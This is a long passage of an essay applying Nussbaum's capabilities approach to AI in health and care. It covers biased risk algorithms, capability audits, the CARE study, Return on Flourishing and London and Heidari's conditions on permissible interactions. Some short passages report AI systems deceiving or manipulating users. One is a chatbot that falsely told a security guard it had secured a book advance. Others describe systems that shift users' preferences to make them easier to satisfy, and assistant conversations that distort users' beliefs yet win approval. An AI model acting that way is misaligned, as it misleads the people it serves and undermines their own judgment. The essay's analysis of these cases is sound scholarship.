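Later researchers have tried to make this kind of mistake easier to catch. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) includes the question of whether what a model predicts is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) reported that there was still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking models in use. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) offers a candidate, AEquity. Its developers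 used a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, and could tell whether predicting total costs, avoidable costs or chronic conditions would produce the least bias. The method compares outcomes that somebody has already recorded, so people still have to think of the right ones.

Another response is to change the spending itself. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025) evaluates two adjustments to the formula that sets payments to Medicare Advantage plans, which enrol many people from minority groups. In data from more than 4.3 million beneficiaries, both adjustments met the targets for fairer spending without making the predictions worse. To assess the effect on capabilities, auditors would next need to find out whether the extra money reaches patients as care they can use.

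### Meals for people with diabetes

Ratti and Graves apply their questions to an imaginary company that delivers customised meals to people with diabetes and wants an AI tool to search electronic health records for the patients who would benefit most. Before examining the tool, its auditors must decide what counts as a benefit. Nussbaum defines bodily health largely by results, such as being well nourished, so Ratti and Graves borrow the health scholar Jennifer Prah Ruger's distinction between health functioning, the outcome a person reaches, and health agency, their ability to pursue the health goals they value. The programme has to support both, because adults decide what they eat and a nutritious meal doesn't help someone who throws it away.

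Conversion factors matter as soon as developers define the problem. Blood sugar is an obvious criterion for selecting patients. People without transport to places with nutritious food are also good candidates, but some may be homeless or in insecure housing, and a programme that requires a freezer and a microwave will not help them. Ratti and Graves would also include indicators of motivation. But if the tool measures motivation by kept appointments, a patient who cannot get to the clinic would wrongly appear unmotivated.

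The developers then choose which records to use. Some hospitals' records export cleanly, while others are scans that software must convert into text, with many gaps and errors. Using only the clean records is convenient, and Ratti and Graves cite a medical data project that openly selected people with plentiful, continuous and complete data. But the scans may come from underserved areas, so a data quality rule that seems sensible could exclude the patients who most need the meals.

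Even good records will lack some test results. One patient may have had no transport to the clinic, another may have ignored medical advice, and a third may have monitored herself carefully at home but never reported the readings. If developers treat the gaps as random, they treat these three patients as alike. Developers can also lose such information in modelling, where they often compress many variables into a few. Access to health care depends on many small circumstances, which the compression may discard as noise.

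Finally, the developers have to judge whether the tool works. Ratti and Graves would compare the meals with cheaper alternatives, such as giving patients nutritional information, and account for people who would have benefited but were missed. They suggest that a threshold can simplify this calculation, for instance by first ensuring that everyone has access to one nutritious meal a day. If the company measures success with glucose tests that patients do themselves, it may be assuming health knowledge that few of them have.

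### The four-step audit

Companies already have ways of auditing the ethics of their software. Some check it against principles such as autonomy, but an auditor may not know what to point to in a program as evidence of autonomy. Others compare its results across groups using fairness metrics, which can conflict with one another. Ratti and Graves propose an internal audit for capabilities, to begin once a preliminary version of the tool exists:

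1. The developers write a detailed account of how they built the tool at each stage, and attach standard documents about the data and the model.
2. Software searches this material for passages that bear on conversion factors, using terms that the internal auditor has chosen with other experts.
3. The internal auditors, who should be ethicists or social scientists, compare these passages with what they have learned about the conditions people need in order to benefit. They may use fairness metrics here to see whom the tool excludes.
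4. The auditors and developers discuss the findings, perhaps in a workshop, and look for changes to the design.

This procedure usefully directs attention to particular decisions. For example, an auditor can find the rule that discards scanned records and ask the person who wrote it to change it. But Ratti and Graves propose the procedure without reporting a trial of it, so there is no evidence yet that it catches problems other audits miss or that companies would act on the results.

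The second step looks weakest. The software can flag only what the developers wrote down, and a team that takes freezers for granted is unlikely to mention them. The auditors could address this by starting from a list of what patients need and asking about every item, especially those missing from the documents. That would take more of their time, which the software is supposed to save.

### Designing for capabilities from the start

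An audit may come too late to change much, so Jacobs (2020), in *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies*, uses Nussbaum's list of capabilities during design. She builds on value sensitive design, an established method in which designers study the values of the people a product will affect. She objects that this method treats what people value as what they ought to value. Nussbaum's list gives designers an independent standard, which they then adapt in discussion with the people affected.

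Designers following Jacobs's method move back and forth between conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. In the conceptual part, they identify the relevant capabilities, the people affected and their conversion factors. In the empirical part, they interview those people and later show them prototypes. In the technical part, they turn each capability into norms and each norm into design requirements. In Jacobs's example of a hypothetical therapy chatbot, the capability is affiliation, which matters to users, who often have nobody to talk to. The norm is that users should be able to have confidential conversations, and the design requirement is that the chatbot should encrypt those conversations.

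For the sake of their health, people with mental illness should have guidance from qualified professionals. This suggests that professionals should monitor the conversations, which they cannot do if only the user can read them. Nussbaum does not allow designers to trade affiliation for health, so Jacobs looks for a design that secures enough of both. The chatbot could keep conversations encrypted but have a panic button, or ask each user at the start for an emergency contact. Both could help, although a person in a crisis may not press the button.

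Jacobs holds that a design may be unjust if it leaves a group of intended users below the threshold of a relevant capability. One of her examples is a public soap dispenser whose sensor did not detect darker skin. This standard suits the dispenser, since a better sensor would have solved the problem, but it is too demanding for a therapy chatbot, because no chatbot could by itself bring everyone with severe depression to an adequate level of health. A fairer test would be whether another feasible design would have left those users better off. Jacobs concedes that designers have no satisfactory way to tell when they have done enough, and recommends going back through the steps with the people affected.

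In *Bridging the Theory-Practice Gap*, Jacobs and IJsselsteijn acknowledge that capability sensitive design had until then existed only in theory, and they discuss it with design experts. Jacobs interviewed nine of these experts for her doctorate about the method's strengths and weaknesses and whether they could use it, according to Eindhoven University of Technology's *How ‘ethics by design’ could remedy the concerns*. Other researchers have since used the method. *Creating Digital Health Technology for Gender Equity* begins the design process by asking which capabilities a new technology should expand and for whom, and *Keeping an AI on the mental health of vulnerable populations* looks for subtle injustices in mental-health chatbots. Interviews can show whether designers find the method workable, but testing whether a product expands anyone's capabilities would require the finished product.

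### What CARE measures

*CARE*, short for Capability Approach for Reproductive Equity, goes further because its developers tried it on people using real tools. Its design part starts from reproductive freedom and identifies the resources a tool should provide to support it. Its evaluation part examines how an existing tool's features and the user's circumstances affect what she can know, decide and do. CARE covers eight of Nussbaum's ten capabilities, leaving out play and relationships with other species.

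The developers recruited twelve people aged 18 to 62. Each researched one question, such as how long an intrauterine device (IUD) lasts, with three tools: Google Search, ChatGPT running GPT-4o mini, and Layla's Got You, a contraception chatbot that gives fixed answers to keywords. The participants spent up to ten minutes with each tool, assessed it for the relevant capabilities and then gave an interview. The researchers coded the transcripts and matched the patterns they found to Nussbaum's list.

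The same feature often helped one person and hindered another, which an average usability score would have hidden. ChatGPT's confident tone led one participant to trust it even though she knew she shouldn't trust it much. Another was more sceptical, wanted to check the sources, and got links to some by asking for statistics. Google's separate sources gave people more control over what they believed, but some found there was too much to read. Layla's Got You tended to send people to a doctor. One participant found this reassuring, while another pointed out that it didn't help someone with an urgent question during sex.

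The study shows that researchers can apply CARE and that it detects differences of this kind. Its sample was twelve highly educated participants in an English-language, American setting, so it cannot establish how common those differences are. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and current chatbots may not have the same faults.

More seriously, CARE counts almost any discouraging experience as a constraint on a capability, with no threshold to separate an irritation from a serious loss. The study reports that repetitive answers constrained participants' emotions because they caused frustration. Nussbaum is concerned with fear that stunts emotional growth, which an unhelpful chatbot is unlikely to cause. The study also reports that a man's bodily integrity suffered because information about IUDs did not apply to him, although he had lost no control over his body. It did not follow participants to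 see whether they could later obtain the contraception or care they wanted.

### Why an average is not enough

CARE produces a profile of each user's gains and losses, which is hard to compare with a budget. Other researchers want a single figure. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, divide flourishing into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. They weight and add the results to get an overall level of flourishing, *F*, across a population. They then define the Return on Flourishing of an AI system or policy as

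RoF = Δ*F* / *C*

where Δ*F* is the change in flourishing and *C* is the cost of the resources invested. The formula lets a company or government compare very different projects, and the weights can give extra importance to people who are badly off.

Suppose a health system closes its nutrition clinic and pays for frozen meals instead, and that we could score three patients' real opportunity to eat well from 0 to 100, with a threshold of 50. One of the patients, Ana, has no freezer.

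| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 55 | 42 |
| Ben | 60 | 75 |
| Chloe | 65 | 78 |
| Average | 60 | 65 |
| People below the threshold | 0 | 1 |

The average rises by five points, so the return is positive whatever the meals cost. Yet Ana has fallen below the minimum that justice requires, and on Nussbaum's view the gains to Ben and Chloe do not make up for it. Giving Ana extra weight may not change the result. If her score gets half the weight and the others get a quarter each, the average still rises, from 58.75 to 59.25. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the cube root, penalises low scores more heavily, but it also rises, from about 59.9 to 62.6.

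Ruan and colleagues recognise the danger of adding all of a system's effects together. They would ordinarily approve an AI system only if its return is positive, no important dimension of flourishing falls below an agreed threshold, and no substantially affected group suffers an unacceptable loss. The result should also hold under different assumptions, and the system should do at least as well as feasible alternatives. These rules would stop many bad projects, but they protect dimensions and groups, whereas Nussbaum's theory protects each person. The project could therefore still pass if Ana, Ben and Chloe belong to the same group.

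Adding a minimum for each individual would fix this in principle, but it would be harder to apply because someone would have to see each person's results. In the workplace pilot that Ruan and colleagues imagine, employees' answers about their well-being stay confidential and the employer receives only aggregated figures. This protects employees well from an intrusive boss, but it also prevents the employer from noticing one worker in Ana's position. An independent assessor could read individual answers and tell the employer only that someone had fallen below the minimum. Ruan and colleagues have not yet tested their framework in a field trial, and they do not think it is ready to serve as an AI system's own objective.

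### Telling a choice from an obstacle

The scores in the table don't show a harder problem, which is that nobody can read a person's opportunities from a database. Records mostly show functionings. Even in the data behind the improved health-risk algorithm, chronic illness is a functioning, just as spending is a record of past treatment. Illness is the more useful measure because few people would choose to have kidney failure, so it is usually safe to assume that someone who has it could use help.

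Diet is more a matter of choice. Suppose two patients in the meal programme leave most of their deliveries uneaten, one because she has nowhere to store them and the other because she prefers her own cooking. The company's data look the same for both, although only the first lacks the opportunity the programme was meant to provide.

Nussbaum's rough check is to look for a hidden obstacle wherever a pattern follows class, sex or race. It works well in the hospital case, because it would be far-fetched to suppose that Black patients had smaller bills simply because they cared less about their health. But the check applies only to groups. If poorer patients waste more food, the meal company has a reason to investigate, but it can't use the check to tell which of them had a choice.

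Ratti and Graves' method comes closer to measuring an individual's opportunities because it breaks each one down into observable conditions. The company can ask whether a patient has a freezer, or how far she lives from a shop. Its weakness is that no list of conditions is complete, as the insured patients in the hospital study show.

Auditors could also ask people what they feel able to do, as CARE's developers did. This may uncover obstacles outsiders would not think of, such as one non-binary participant's wariness of medical sources because of transphobia. People's answers are less reliable about options they have never known or have learned not to expect. The participant who trusted ChatGPT's confident tone might well have said she could make an informed decision, even if its answer was wrong.

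The most convincing evidence comes from removing a suspected obstacle and seeing what people do. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients with a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care, so the lower uptake with White doctors did not only reflect a settled preference against that care. The meal company could similarly lend freezers to a randomly chosen half of its patients. If those patients then ate more of the meals than the others, storage had been a barrier. Otherwise, they might have been choosing not to eat the meals, or the company might have guessed the wrong obstacle.

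Even a good experiment would not show how much opportunity is enough. A patient who can reach a clinic by a three-hour bus journey has some access to care, but data about her journey cannot establish whether that access is enough. Williams and Wen (2021), in *Human Capabilities as Guiding Lights for the Field of AI-HRI*, ask how to tell when a person has reached a given level of a capability, and who should decide. They also reviewed seventeen research papers from a 2020 meeting on AI and human-robot interaction and found that only five engaged with any of Nussbaum's ten capabilities.

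## The view that AI must keep people above a minimum and free to follow their own plans

An audit can show that an AI tool helps some people and shuts others out, but auditors still need a standard for deciding when that makes the tool wrong. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) proposes one and states it mathematically. Under this standard, an AI system must leave every competent adult it affects, whether or not they use it, able to live above the minimum that Nussbaum's theory requires and free to pursue the kind of life they value most.

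### From resources to ways of living

London and Heidari build on Sen's notation for how people turn resources into functionings. An imaginary older woman, Ruth, who lives alone and likes to read books from the public library, can serve as an example to make the symbols easier to follow.

| Symbol | What it stands for | In Ruth's life |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | The resources a person has, including information and any AI system available to her | Her pension, her flat, a library card |
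| *X* | All the combinations of resources she could get | Whatever she could buy or borrow |
| *c* | Her personal characteristics, including trained skills | She reads well but walks slowly |
| *s* | The social conditions around her, from roads to customs | A bus runs to the library, and nobody minds a woman travelling alone |
| *f* | One way of using her resources | Taking the bus and borrowing a novel |
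| *F* | All the ways of using them that are open to her | She could also sell her books or start a reading group |
| *b* | The functionings that result, taken together | A life of reading, cooking and seeing friends |
| *Q* | Every *b* she could choose | All the ways she could really live |

The basic equation is *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*), where *s* and *c* contain the conversion factors. A change in *x*, *s* or *c* may remove an option. Each *b* is a whole way of living, so a single parent who must choose between working long hours and staying at home has two entries in *Q*, and none that combines them.

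Some of the options in *Q* may be too poor to count as a decent life. London and Heidari therefore use a function, *r*, to rate each way of living on the ten central capabilities, and write *θ* for the thresholds. The options that reach every threshold make up the smaller set *Q*\*, which they call the person's real freedom:

*Q*\* = { *b* in *Q* : *r*(*b*) ≥ *θ* on every capability }

They let *θ* vary with a person's characteristics, because some people have disabilities so profound that no arrangement would bring them up to the usual level of a capability such as control over their environment. This departs from Nussbaum's theory, which sets the same goal for everyone.

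The ratings in *r* are meant to be objective. A separate function, *v*, scores each way of living on each of the person's own considered goals. If Ruth cares about her garden and her grandson, *v* gives every option two scores and does not add them up. One option beats another if it is at least as good for all her goals and better for at least one. Her best options are those that nothing else in *Q* beats, and London and Heidari call this set *M*. They use *u* for any other preference, such as a passing desire that she would disown on reflection.

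### Two conditions for treating a person permissibly

London and Heidari count as an interaction anything that another person or an AI system does to change someone's resources, characteristics or social conditions. They propose two conditions that every permissible interaction must meet:

1. The minimum condition: if *Q*\* contained at least one option before the interaction, it must contain at least one afterwards.
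2. The life-plan condition: for each option that was in *M* before, the person must afterwards have one that is at least as good by her own considered values, *v*.

Suppose only health and practical reason are at stake for Ruth, and the threshold for each is 5. With a daily carer who manages her meals and medicines, she scores 6 on health and 6 on practical reason, or (6,6). If she runs her own household and keeps up her garden, she scores (5,7), because she takes more risks but plans more of her life herself. She cares most about the garden and finds the two options equally good in other respects, so her life plan depends on (5,7).

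A company installs a care system that replaces both options with a supervised routine. The software chooses her meals, sets her bedtime and keeps the garden door locked. Her health is excellent but she decides very little, so she scores (10,4).

| | Ruth's options | Highest total | Options in *Q*\* | Minimum condition | Life-plan condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (6,6) and (5,7) | 12 | 2 | | |
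| The routine replaces both | (10,4) | 14 | 0 | Fails | Fails |
| The system removes only (5,7) | (6,6) | 12 | 1 | Holds | Fails |

The routine leaves *Q*\* empty because Ruth's only option falls below the threshold for practical reason. The total still rises from 12 to 14, so a designer who added up the scores would think the routine had improved her life. If the system removes only (5,7), the total doesn't change. The minimum condition holds because Ruth can still live above both thresholds with the carer's help, but the life-plan condition fails because she has lost her garden and nothing that remains is as good by her own values.

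Both conditions concern the options Ruth has before she chooses. The company would have met both if it had offered her the routine and left her other options in place, even if she had accepted the routine.

The life-plan condition is very strict. If the carer's help would also let Ruth see more of her grandson, neither option beats the other, and removing either one violates the condition. The more goals a person has, the more of her options the condition is likely to protect. It would rule out ordinary competition if it applied to everyone an AI system affects. London and Heidari's examples of beneficial AI include a small business owner who uses a generative model to build web pages and marketing material. Suppose she draws customers away from a rival, who has to close the shop that was his life's work. He has lost his best option and has nothing as good, so the condition, read literally,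 makes the interaction impermissible, even though he never had a right to those customers.

London and Heidari say that people may pursue any reasonable plan that respects others' basic entitlements. This explains why a spam filter does not wrong a fraudster, but it does not resolve the case of the honest shopkeeper. They also acknowledge that their model does not settle how to rank different people's interests. The condition is more plausible if it covers only the people a system serves, monitors or makes decisions about, such as Ruth.

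The minimum condition does not protect someone who already lives below a threshold, because their *Q*\* is empty and no interaction can empty it. London and Heidari add in a note that an interaction must at least not further reduce such a person's access to the central capabilities. That note matters more than the condition for people in Vasanti's position during her marriage.

### Trivial and meaningful benefit

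An AI system can meet both conditions without benefiting anyone. London and Heidari say a system provides a weak benefit if it improves the options in *Q* only according to *u*. Their example is a smart speaker that lets someone play music without reaching for a phone. Almost any product provides a weak benefit to somebody, so a company can easily advertise a convenience as something more. In an article by Carnegie Mellon University, London asks how many people bought an Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and no longer use it.

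A benefit is meaningful if it improves a person's real freedom, *Q*\*, or her best options by her own values, *M*. London and Heidari call providing such a benefit assistance. Software that plans supply routes after an earthquake can assist people by restoring their access to food and medicine. A meal planner can assist a man in the early stages of cognitive decline who loves to cook for his friends, even if he is still above every threshold. The same planner would be a trivial convenience to someone who shops without difficulty and has no interest in food. Developers therefore need to know who will use a product to tell whether it assists anyone.

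Assistance also creates a risk, because once the man relies on the planner to eat properly, a fault that used to be a nuisance can endanger his health.

Information counts as a resource in the model, so an accurate answer from a chatbot adds to *x*. But it adds no options to *Q* if the person cannot act on it, as when a chatbot tells a domestic worker to report an employer who also owns the room she sleeps in. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests for this failure with scenarios that fix a person's conversion factors but only partly state them in the user's message. The AI model must recognise these factors and give advice the person could follow. A good result would not establish that the benefit was meaningful, because people can follow advice about things that hardly matter to them.

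London and Heidari's formula for improving real freedom contains a mistake. They regard lifting someone above a threshold she could not reach before as the most significant kind of benefit. But the formula requires a new option to be better than one already in *Q*\*, and a person below a threshold has no options in *Q*\*. Taken literally, the formula does not count moving someone from (6,4) to (6,6) as an improvement, so it leaves out the people with the strongest claim to help. A simple fix is to stipulate that any change from an empty *Q*\* to a non-empty one is an improvement.

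### When an AI system may override a person's choice

Someone who acts paternalistically interferes with another person's choice for her own good. London and Heidari think this is occasionally a form of assistance, and adapt an example from the philosopher Alan Goldman. Two friends are talking on a subway platform. One of them wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in the conversation that he steps onto a downtown train, and the other drags him off. Paternalism towards a competent adult is justified only if all of the following are true:

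1. The person who interferes knows what the other would choose if he were well informed and had thought about it.
2. The other person is ignorant of some fact that would change his choice.
3. There is no way to tell him in time for him to choose for himself.
4. The interference does not burden him more than the risk of missing the better option warrants.

The friend on the platform meets all four conditions, but he would have failed the last if he had stopped the whole train or caused an injury. Automatic brakes in a car can meet them too. The driver does not want to crash, has not seen the lorry ahead and could not react to an explanation in time, and a sudden stop is a minor burden compared with a crash.

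Some of London and Heidari's other examples fit the four conditions less well. One is software that a person installs before going drinking, to stop himself from sending messages he would regret. A drunk person may know all the relevant facts and not care about them, so the condition about ignorance does not hold. The software is acceptable because he chose it himself while sober, for a limited time and purpose, but consent is not one of the four conditions.

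*Positive Alignment* (2026) raises the questions of when an AI system designed to support flourishing may resist what a user says she wants, and who has the standing to define flourishing. On London and Heidari's account, the system would have to follow the user's own considered values rather than a company's idea of a good life, so it would need to know what those values are.

Current evidence suggests that AI systems are bad at predicting how a particular person differs from the average, which paternalism requires. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested "digital twins", which are language models that imitate particular people. They gave each twin its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to both in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged only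 about 0.20. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, while a model with no information about the individual scored 0.734. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) also found that twins can reproduce average effects but reveal little about which individuals differ from the average. These experiments mostly concerned attitudes and everyday choices. An assistant that had known someone for years might do better with that person's deepest values, but that would need testing.

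People also misjudge what others want. When a patient can no longer decide for herself, the law often asks a relative to choose as she would have chosen (substituted judgement). *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that relatives' predictions are often inaccurate, and defends using AI to improve them. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects to predictors trained on a patient's digital traces. If her messages reveal what she wanted, the family can read them, and if they don't, the predictor relies on what similar people tend to want. The objection is strong when the family can find the relevant messages, but they may not have time to search through years of them.

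None of this justifies overriding Ruth, because she can speak for herself. A son considering installing a monitoring system has weeks to explain it to her, so he doesn't meet the condition that there be no time to inform her, however well he knows her values.

### Five ways of wronging someone

London and Heidari complain that discussions of AI ethics group too many different problems under fairness and bias. They distinguish five wrongs by asking whose ends an interaction serves and how one person gets another to go along with it. The case of Ruth, whose son Daniel wants sensors in her flat that report her movements to his phone, illustrates much of this.

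If Daniel installs them because he cares about her safety, although she has thought about it and prefers her privacy, his paternalism is unjustified. Such disagreements are common enough to worry about. Berridge (2019), in *Do Older Adults and Their Children Agree*, interviewed 18 older women and 10 of their adult children about location tracking, in-home sensors and web cameras. The children liked each technology more than their mothers did, and underestimated how well their mothers could understand it and how important it was to involve them in the decision. The sample is small, but the findings are a reason to distrust a child who says he knows what his mother would want.

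Daniel coerces Ruth if he gets her agreement by threatening to stop helping her with the rent. A threat can also be implicit. Participants in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* worried that their children would start a conversation about moving out if the children knew too much. Daniel uses the same fear if he lets Ruth believe that refusing the sensors will lead to that conversation. He deceives her if he says that the sensors only detect falls, when they also record her visitors. London and Heidari can explain why deception takes away freedom even when it removes none of a person's options, because information is one of the resources people need to choose.

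Exploitation induces a person to act in a way that materially benefits someone else. A social media company exploits its users if it profits from keeping them online when this damages their health. It may also deceive them, for instance with a confusing menu that leads them to agree to something they don't want, but exploitation does not require deception.

Domination is the broadest of the five. One person dominates another if he has enough power over her information or circumstances to get her to do what he wants, regardless of her own values. He may do this for reasons other than her good or anyone's profit. For example, someone who controls what a platform shows its users might spread misinformation to win support for a political movement. London and Heidari treat paternalism and exploitation as forms of domination, and coercion and deception as common means to both.

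The distinctions are useful because the remedies differ. Better disclosure would end Daniel's deception, but it would do nothing about a threat that Ruth already understands.

Exploitation fits the mathematics least well. A firm might offer a poor worker very low pay to label training data, without lying to or threatening her. The offer gives her one more option and removes none. London and Heidari say that unfair terms violate the minimum condition, because affiliation requires others to treat her as an equal. But adding an option cannot empty *Q*\*. If she already had a decent alternative, she still has it, and if she had none, the minimum condition does not apply. The wrong is in the terms of the offer, which a list of her options does not record.

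All five wrongs also involve somebody who wants something from the victim. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, describes a case where such a person is hard to find. A security guard in Guangdong, China, who worked twelve-hour shifts, showed a chatbot the poems he wrote in his spare time. Over several months it praised his work, claimed to have negotiated a 100,000-yuan advance and sent him to a meeting place to sign the contract. Nobody came. He printed more than five hundred pages of the chats and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation. The chatbot had misled him about what was open to him, but Ji does not report that anyone at the company intended this. London and Heidari's two conditions fit such cases better than their list of wrongs, because the conditions apply to whatever an AI system does to a person's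 options, whether or not somebody wanted something from that person.

### Thresholds and automated checks

The thresholds are inputs to the model, so it can't be used to determine which values are right. Ruth's example shows how much depends on them. If the threshold for practical reason were 4 instead of 5, the supervised routine would leave her with an option in *Q*\* and would meet the minimum condition.

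For similar reasons, London and Heidari do not intend anyone to turn the model into software that certifies AI systems automatically, and they foresee serious ethical and technical difficulties with doing so. A program could compare 4 with 5, but someone would first have to decide that a life with a locked garden door deserves a 4. The program would also need a list of all the ways Ruth could live and a reliable account of her values. A company that supplied this information itself could easily arrange to pass. The model is more useful to a design team that has to explain which of Ruth's options its product would close, and how the team knows she can do without them.

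### When AI changes the person

London and Heidari assess an interaction at a single moment and set aside its effects over a lifetime. This is a serious limitation for technology that people live with. Detels, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Renegotiating autonomy and safety*, followed 21 older adults in one housing complex for more than a year after they received home monitoring systems. At first they mostly welcomed the devices, because they trusted the community organisation providing them and worried about falling ill alone. Eight months later, several had unplugged their sensor mattresses, which were uncomfortable and set off false alarms that woke their children with phone calls. One cooked on a lower heat to avoid triggering the smoke detector. Others kept devices they thought useless because the data reassured their families.

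A check on the day of installation would probably have found that the system added a resource and took nothing away. Most of the later changes were small, and a person can cook more gently and still follow her life plan. But someone who arranges her days around what her children might see is less free than that check would have indicated, and someone who unplugs the mattress loses its protection. One participant, whose spouse was nearly ninety and had high blood pressure, felt no such conflict and valued the mattress as a kind of insurance. Assessors would therefore have to return after some months and ask each person what she had stopped doing.

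*Perceived Algorithmic Care Intensity and Older Adults' Autonomy in Community Smart Care* (Huang, 2026) reports effects in the same direction. In an experiment with 233 older adults, those who read about a more intensive form of algorithmic care reported less autonomy, partly because they felt the system was deciding for them and partly because they felt watched. A survey of 298 people in real care settings showed the same pattern. Both studies measured how free people felt, which may differ from how many options they had.

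A system can also change what a person is able to do. If software plans Ruth's days for two years, she may lose the skill of planning them, and with it the option of running her own household, even though no one took that option away. London and Heidari recognise that a person's characteristics, *c*, change over long periods, but they hold *c* fixed when they assess an interaction. Letting the thresholds depend on *c* adds a danger they do not discuss. If a system weakens Ruth's abilities so badly that she can no longer reach the usual threshold, her threshold might fall too, and the system would pass the assessment because of the damage it had done. Assessors could prevent this by using the thresholds that applied to her before she began using the system.

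Changes in values are harder to deal with, and London and Heidari leave them to later work by holding *v* fixed. Ji objects that assistance, as they define it, presupposes an already formed life plan, whereas people often make their biggest decisions while they are still finding out what they want. A student choosing a career does not yet know what she will come to value in it. The criticism is right about the life-plan condition, which has nothing definite to protect until she has some considered goals. It is less fair to the model as a whole, because London and Heidari base the thresholds on everyone's interest in being able to form and revise a plan, and they include practical reason among the protected capabilities. A chatbot could therefore fail the minimum condition if it left the student unable to think about her future, though probably not if it merely steered her towards a fashionable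 profession.

An assistant can do harm if its designer assumes that people's values are fixed. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model people whose assistants both learn their values and influence them. Suppose that a woman's values stand at 0 on a scale, and that her circumstances change so that 1 would suit her better. At each step, experience moves her a fifth of the way towards 1, but her assistant pulls her back towards its estimate of her values by three tenths of the gap between the two. The assistant corrects that estimate by only a tenth of the gap each time. By their equations, she reaches 0.42 after five steps, whereas without the assistant she would have reached 0.67. The assistant slows her down because, although it is faithful to her values as it estimates them, its estimate is out of date.

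One of the simulation's assumptions, that people do better as their values come to fit their surroundings, is in tension with the capabilities approach. By this measure, a girl whose community discourages her from studying might do better if she stopped wanting to study. Sen would call that adaptation to deprivation, and an assistant might help her by reminding her of her old ambition. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no prescriptive ethical claims, so a designer could not use their result alone to decide which changes in values to encourage.

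Judging a system by the values people end up with would be worse. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) warns that a system optimised to satisfy users' future preferences will tend to influence them so that they become easier to satisfy. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes giving weight to a person's past, present and expected future values. That is a reasonable way for her to make her own decisions, but if a company's product shapes her future values, the company would partly control the standard for judging the product.

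Users' approval does not solve the problem either. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments for her or lead her to act against her values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, and the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm. But in separate feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm. Some people who had sent messages written by the assistant later regretted it and said the words were not their own. In London and Heidari's terms, a thumbs-up may reflect *u* when we need to know *v*.

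*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes people who learn more about what they already want from people whose informed preferences change. If Ruth finds out that gardening causes her back pain, she may give it up without changing her values. If she prefers quiet days indoors after two years with the care system, it is hard to say whether she has changed her mind or got used to a loss. Removing (5,7) wronged her according to her old values, but may not have according to her new ones.

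The company could avoid settling this by keeping (5,7) open the whole time. The life-plan condition would then hold under either set of values, whether Ruth drifted away from her garden or returned to it. For the option to stay open, Ruth would need an unlocked door, the strength to dig, and some recent practice in running her own day.

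## The view that access to AI is itself owed to people

London and Heidari's two conditions limit what an AI system may do to the people it affects, but they leave open whether anyone is entitled to AI. The philosopher Alessandra Buccella (2022), in *“AI for all” is a matter of social justice*, argues that everyone is entitled to it, at least in societies that routinely use it. She thinks AI has changed what some central capabilities involve, so people without access to it lack part of what justice guarantees them.

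### From capabilities to access

Buccella begins by placing AI among the technologies that have reshaped whole societies:

1. Radically transformative technologies change what at least some capabilities consist of, and what people need in order to have and use them.
2. AI does this.
3. AI is therefore a radically transformative technology.

She then derives a duty:

1. A society is just if it grants the central capabilities to every member.
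2. To grant a capability, it must meet the conditions for having and using it, and also for opting out of it.
3. Meeting those conditions means giving people practical and intellectual access to them.
4. A radically transformative technology can itself become one of the conditions.
5. Where AI has transformed a capability, granting it therefore requires practical and intellectual access to AI.
6. A society in which this has happened is just only if all its members have that access.

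Buccella's conclusion that AI is radically transformative doesn't follow from her argument as worded, because lesser technologies might change capabilities too. It does follow if "radically transformative" means changing capabilities, which is how she later uses the term. To derive the duty, she also needs to start from "just only if" instead of "just if", a change Nussbaum would accept.

The more serious difficulty is showing that AI has become a condition of a central capability. Buccella compares AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which changed people's working lives, laws and expectations as well as their equipment. She discusses seven of Nussbaum's ten capabilities but admits she has no principled way to tell when AI has transformed one. Affiliation is among her more persuasive examples. Social media and dating apps have changed what people expect of a friend or partner,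 and she holds that access to such products has been one of the conditions of affiliation since the coronavirus pandemic.

Some of Buccella's other examples support a different duty. Machine learning protects life by helping to predict natural disasters and coordinate evacuations. But a villager in the path of a flood needs a warning and a way out, and doesn't need access to AI herself. A deaf employee who follows meetings through speech-to-text software does need the tool. Buccella allows that access can take many forms, which may cover the villager too, but then "access" sometimes means only benefiting from other people's use of AI. A government's duties will therefore differ from one capability to the next.

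### What access includes

Buccella explains access by imagining an alien who lands in a city where bicycles are the only means of transport. To live there, the alien needs practical access to a bicycle, which it could own, rent or borrow. It also needs intellectual access, meaning the chance to learn what bicycles are and how they work. In Buccella's view, the government is responsible for providing both, and a government that grants cycling as a fundamental capability would offer free bicycles and lessons to anyone who wanted them.

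She applies this to AI in *AI and Social Justice*, a shorter restatement of her argument on the Blog of the APA. Practical access to AI requires at least a computer, high-speed internet and some basic software. Intellectual access includes education about how AI works, how it affects society and where it goes wrong.

### Whether people can still refuse AI

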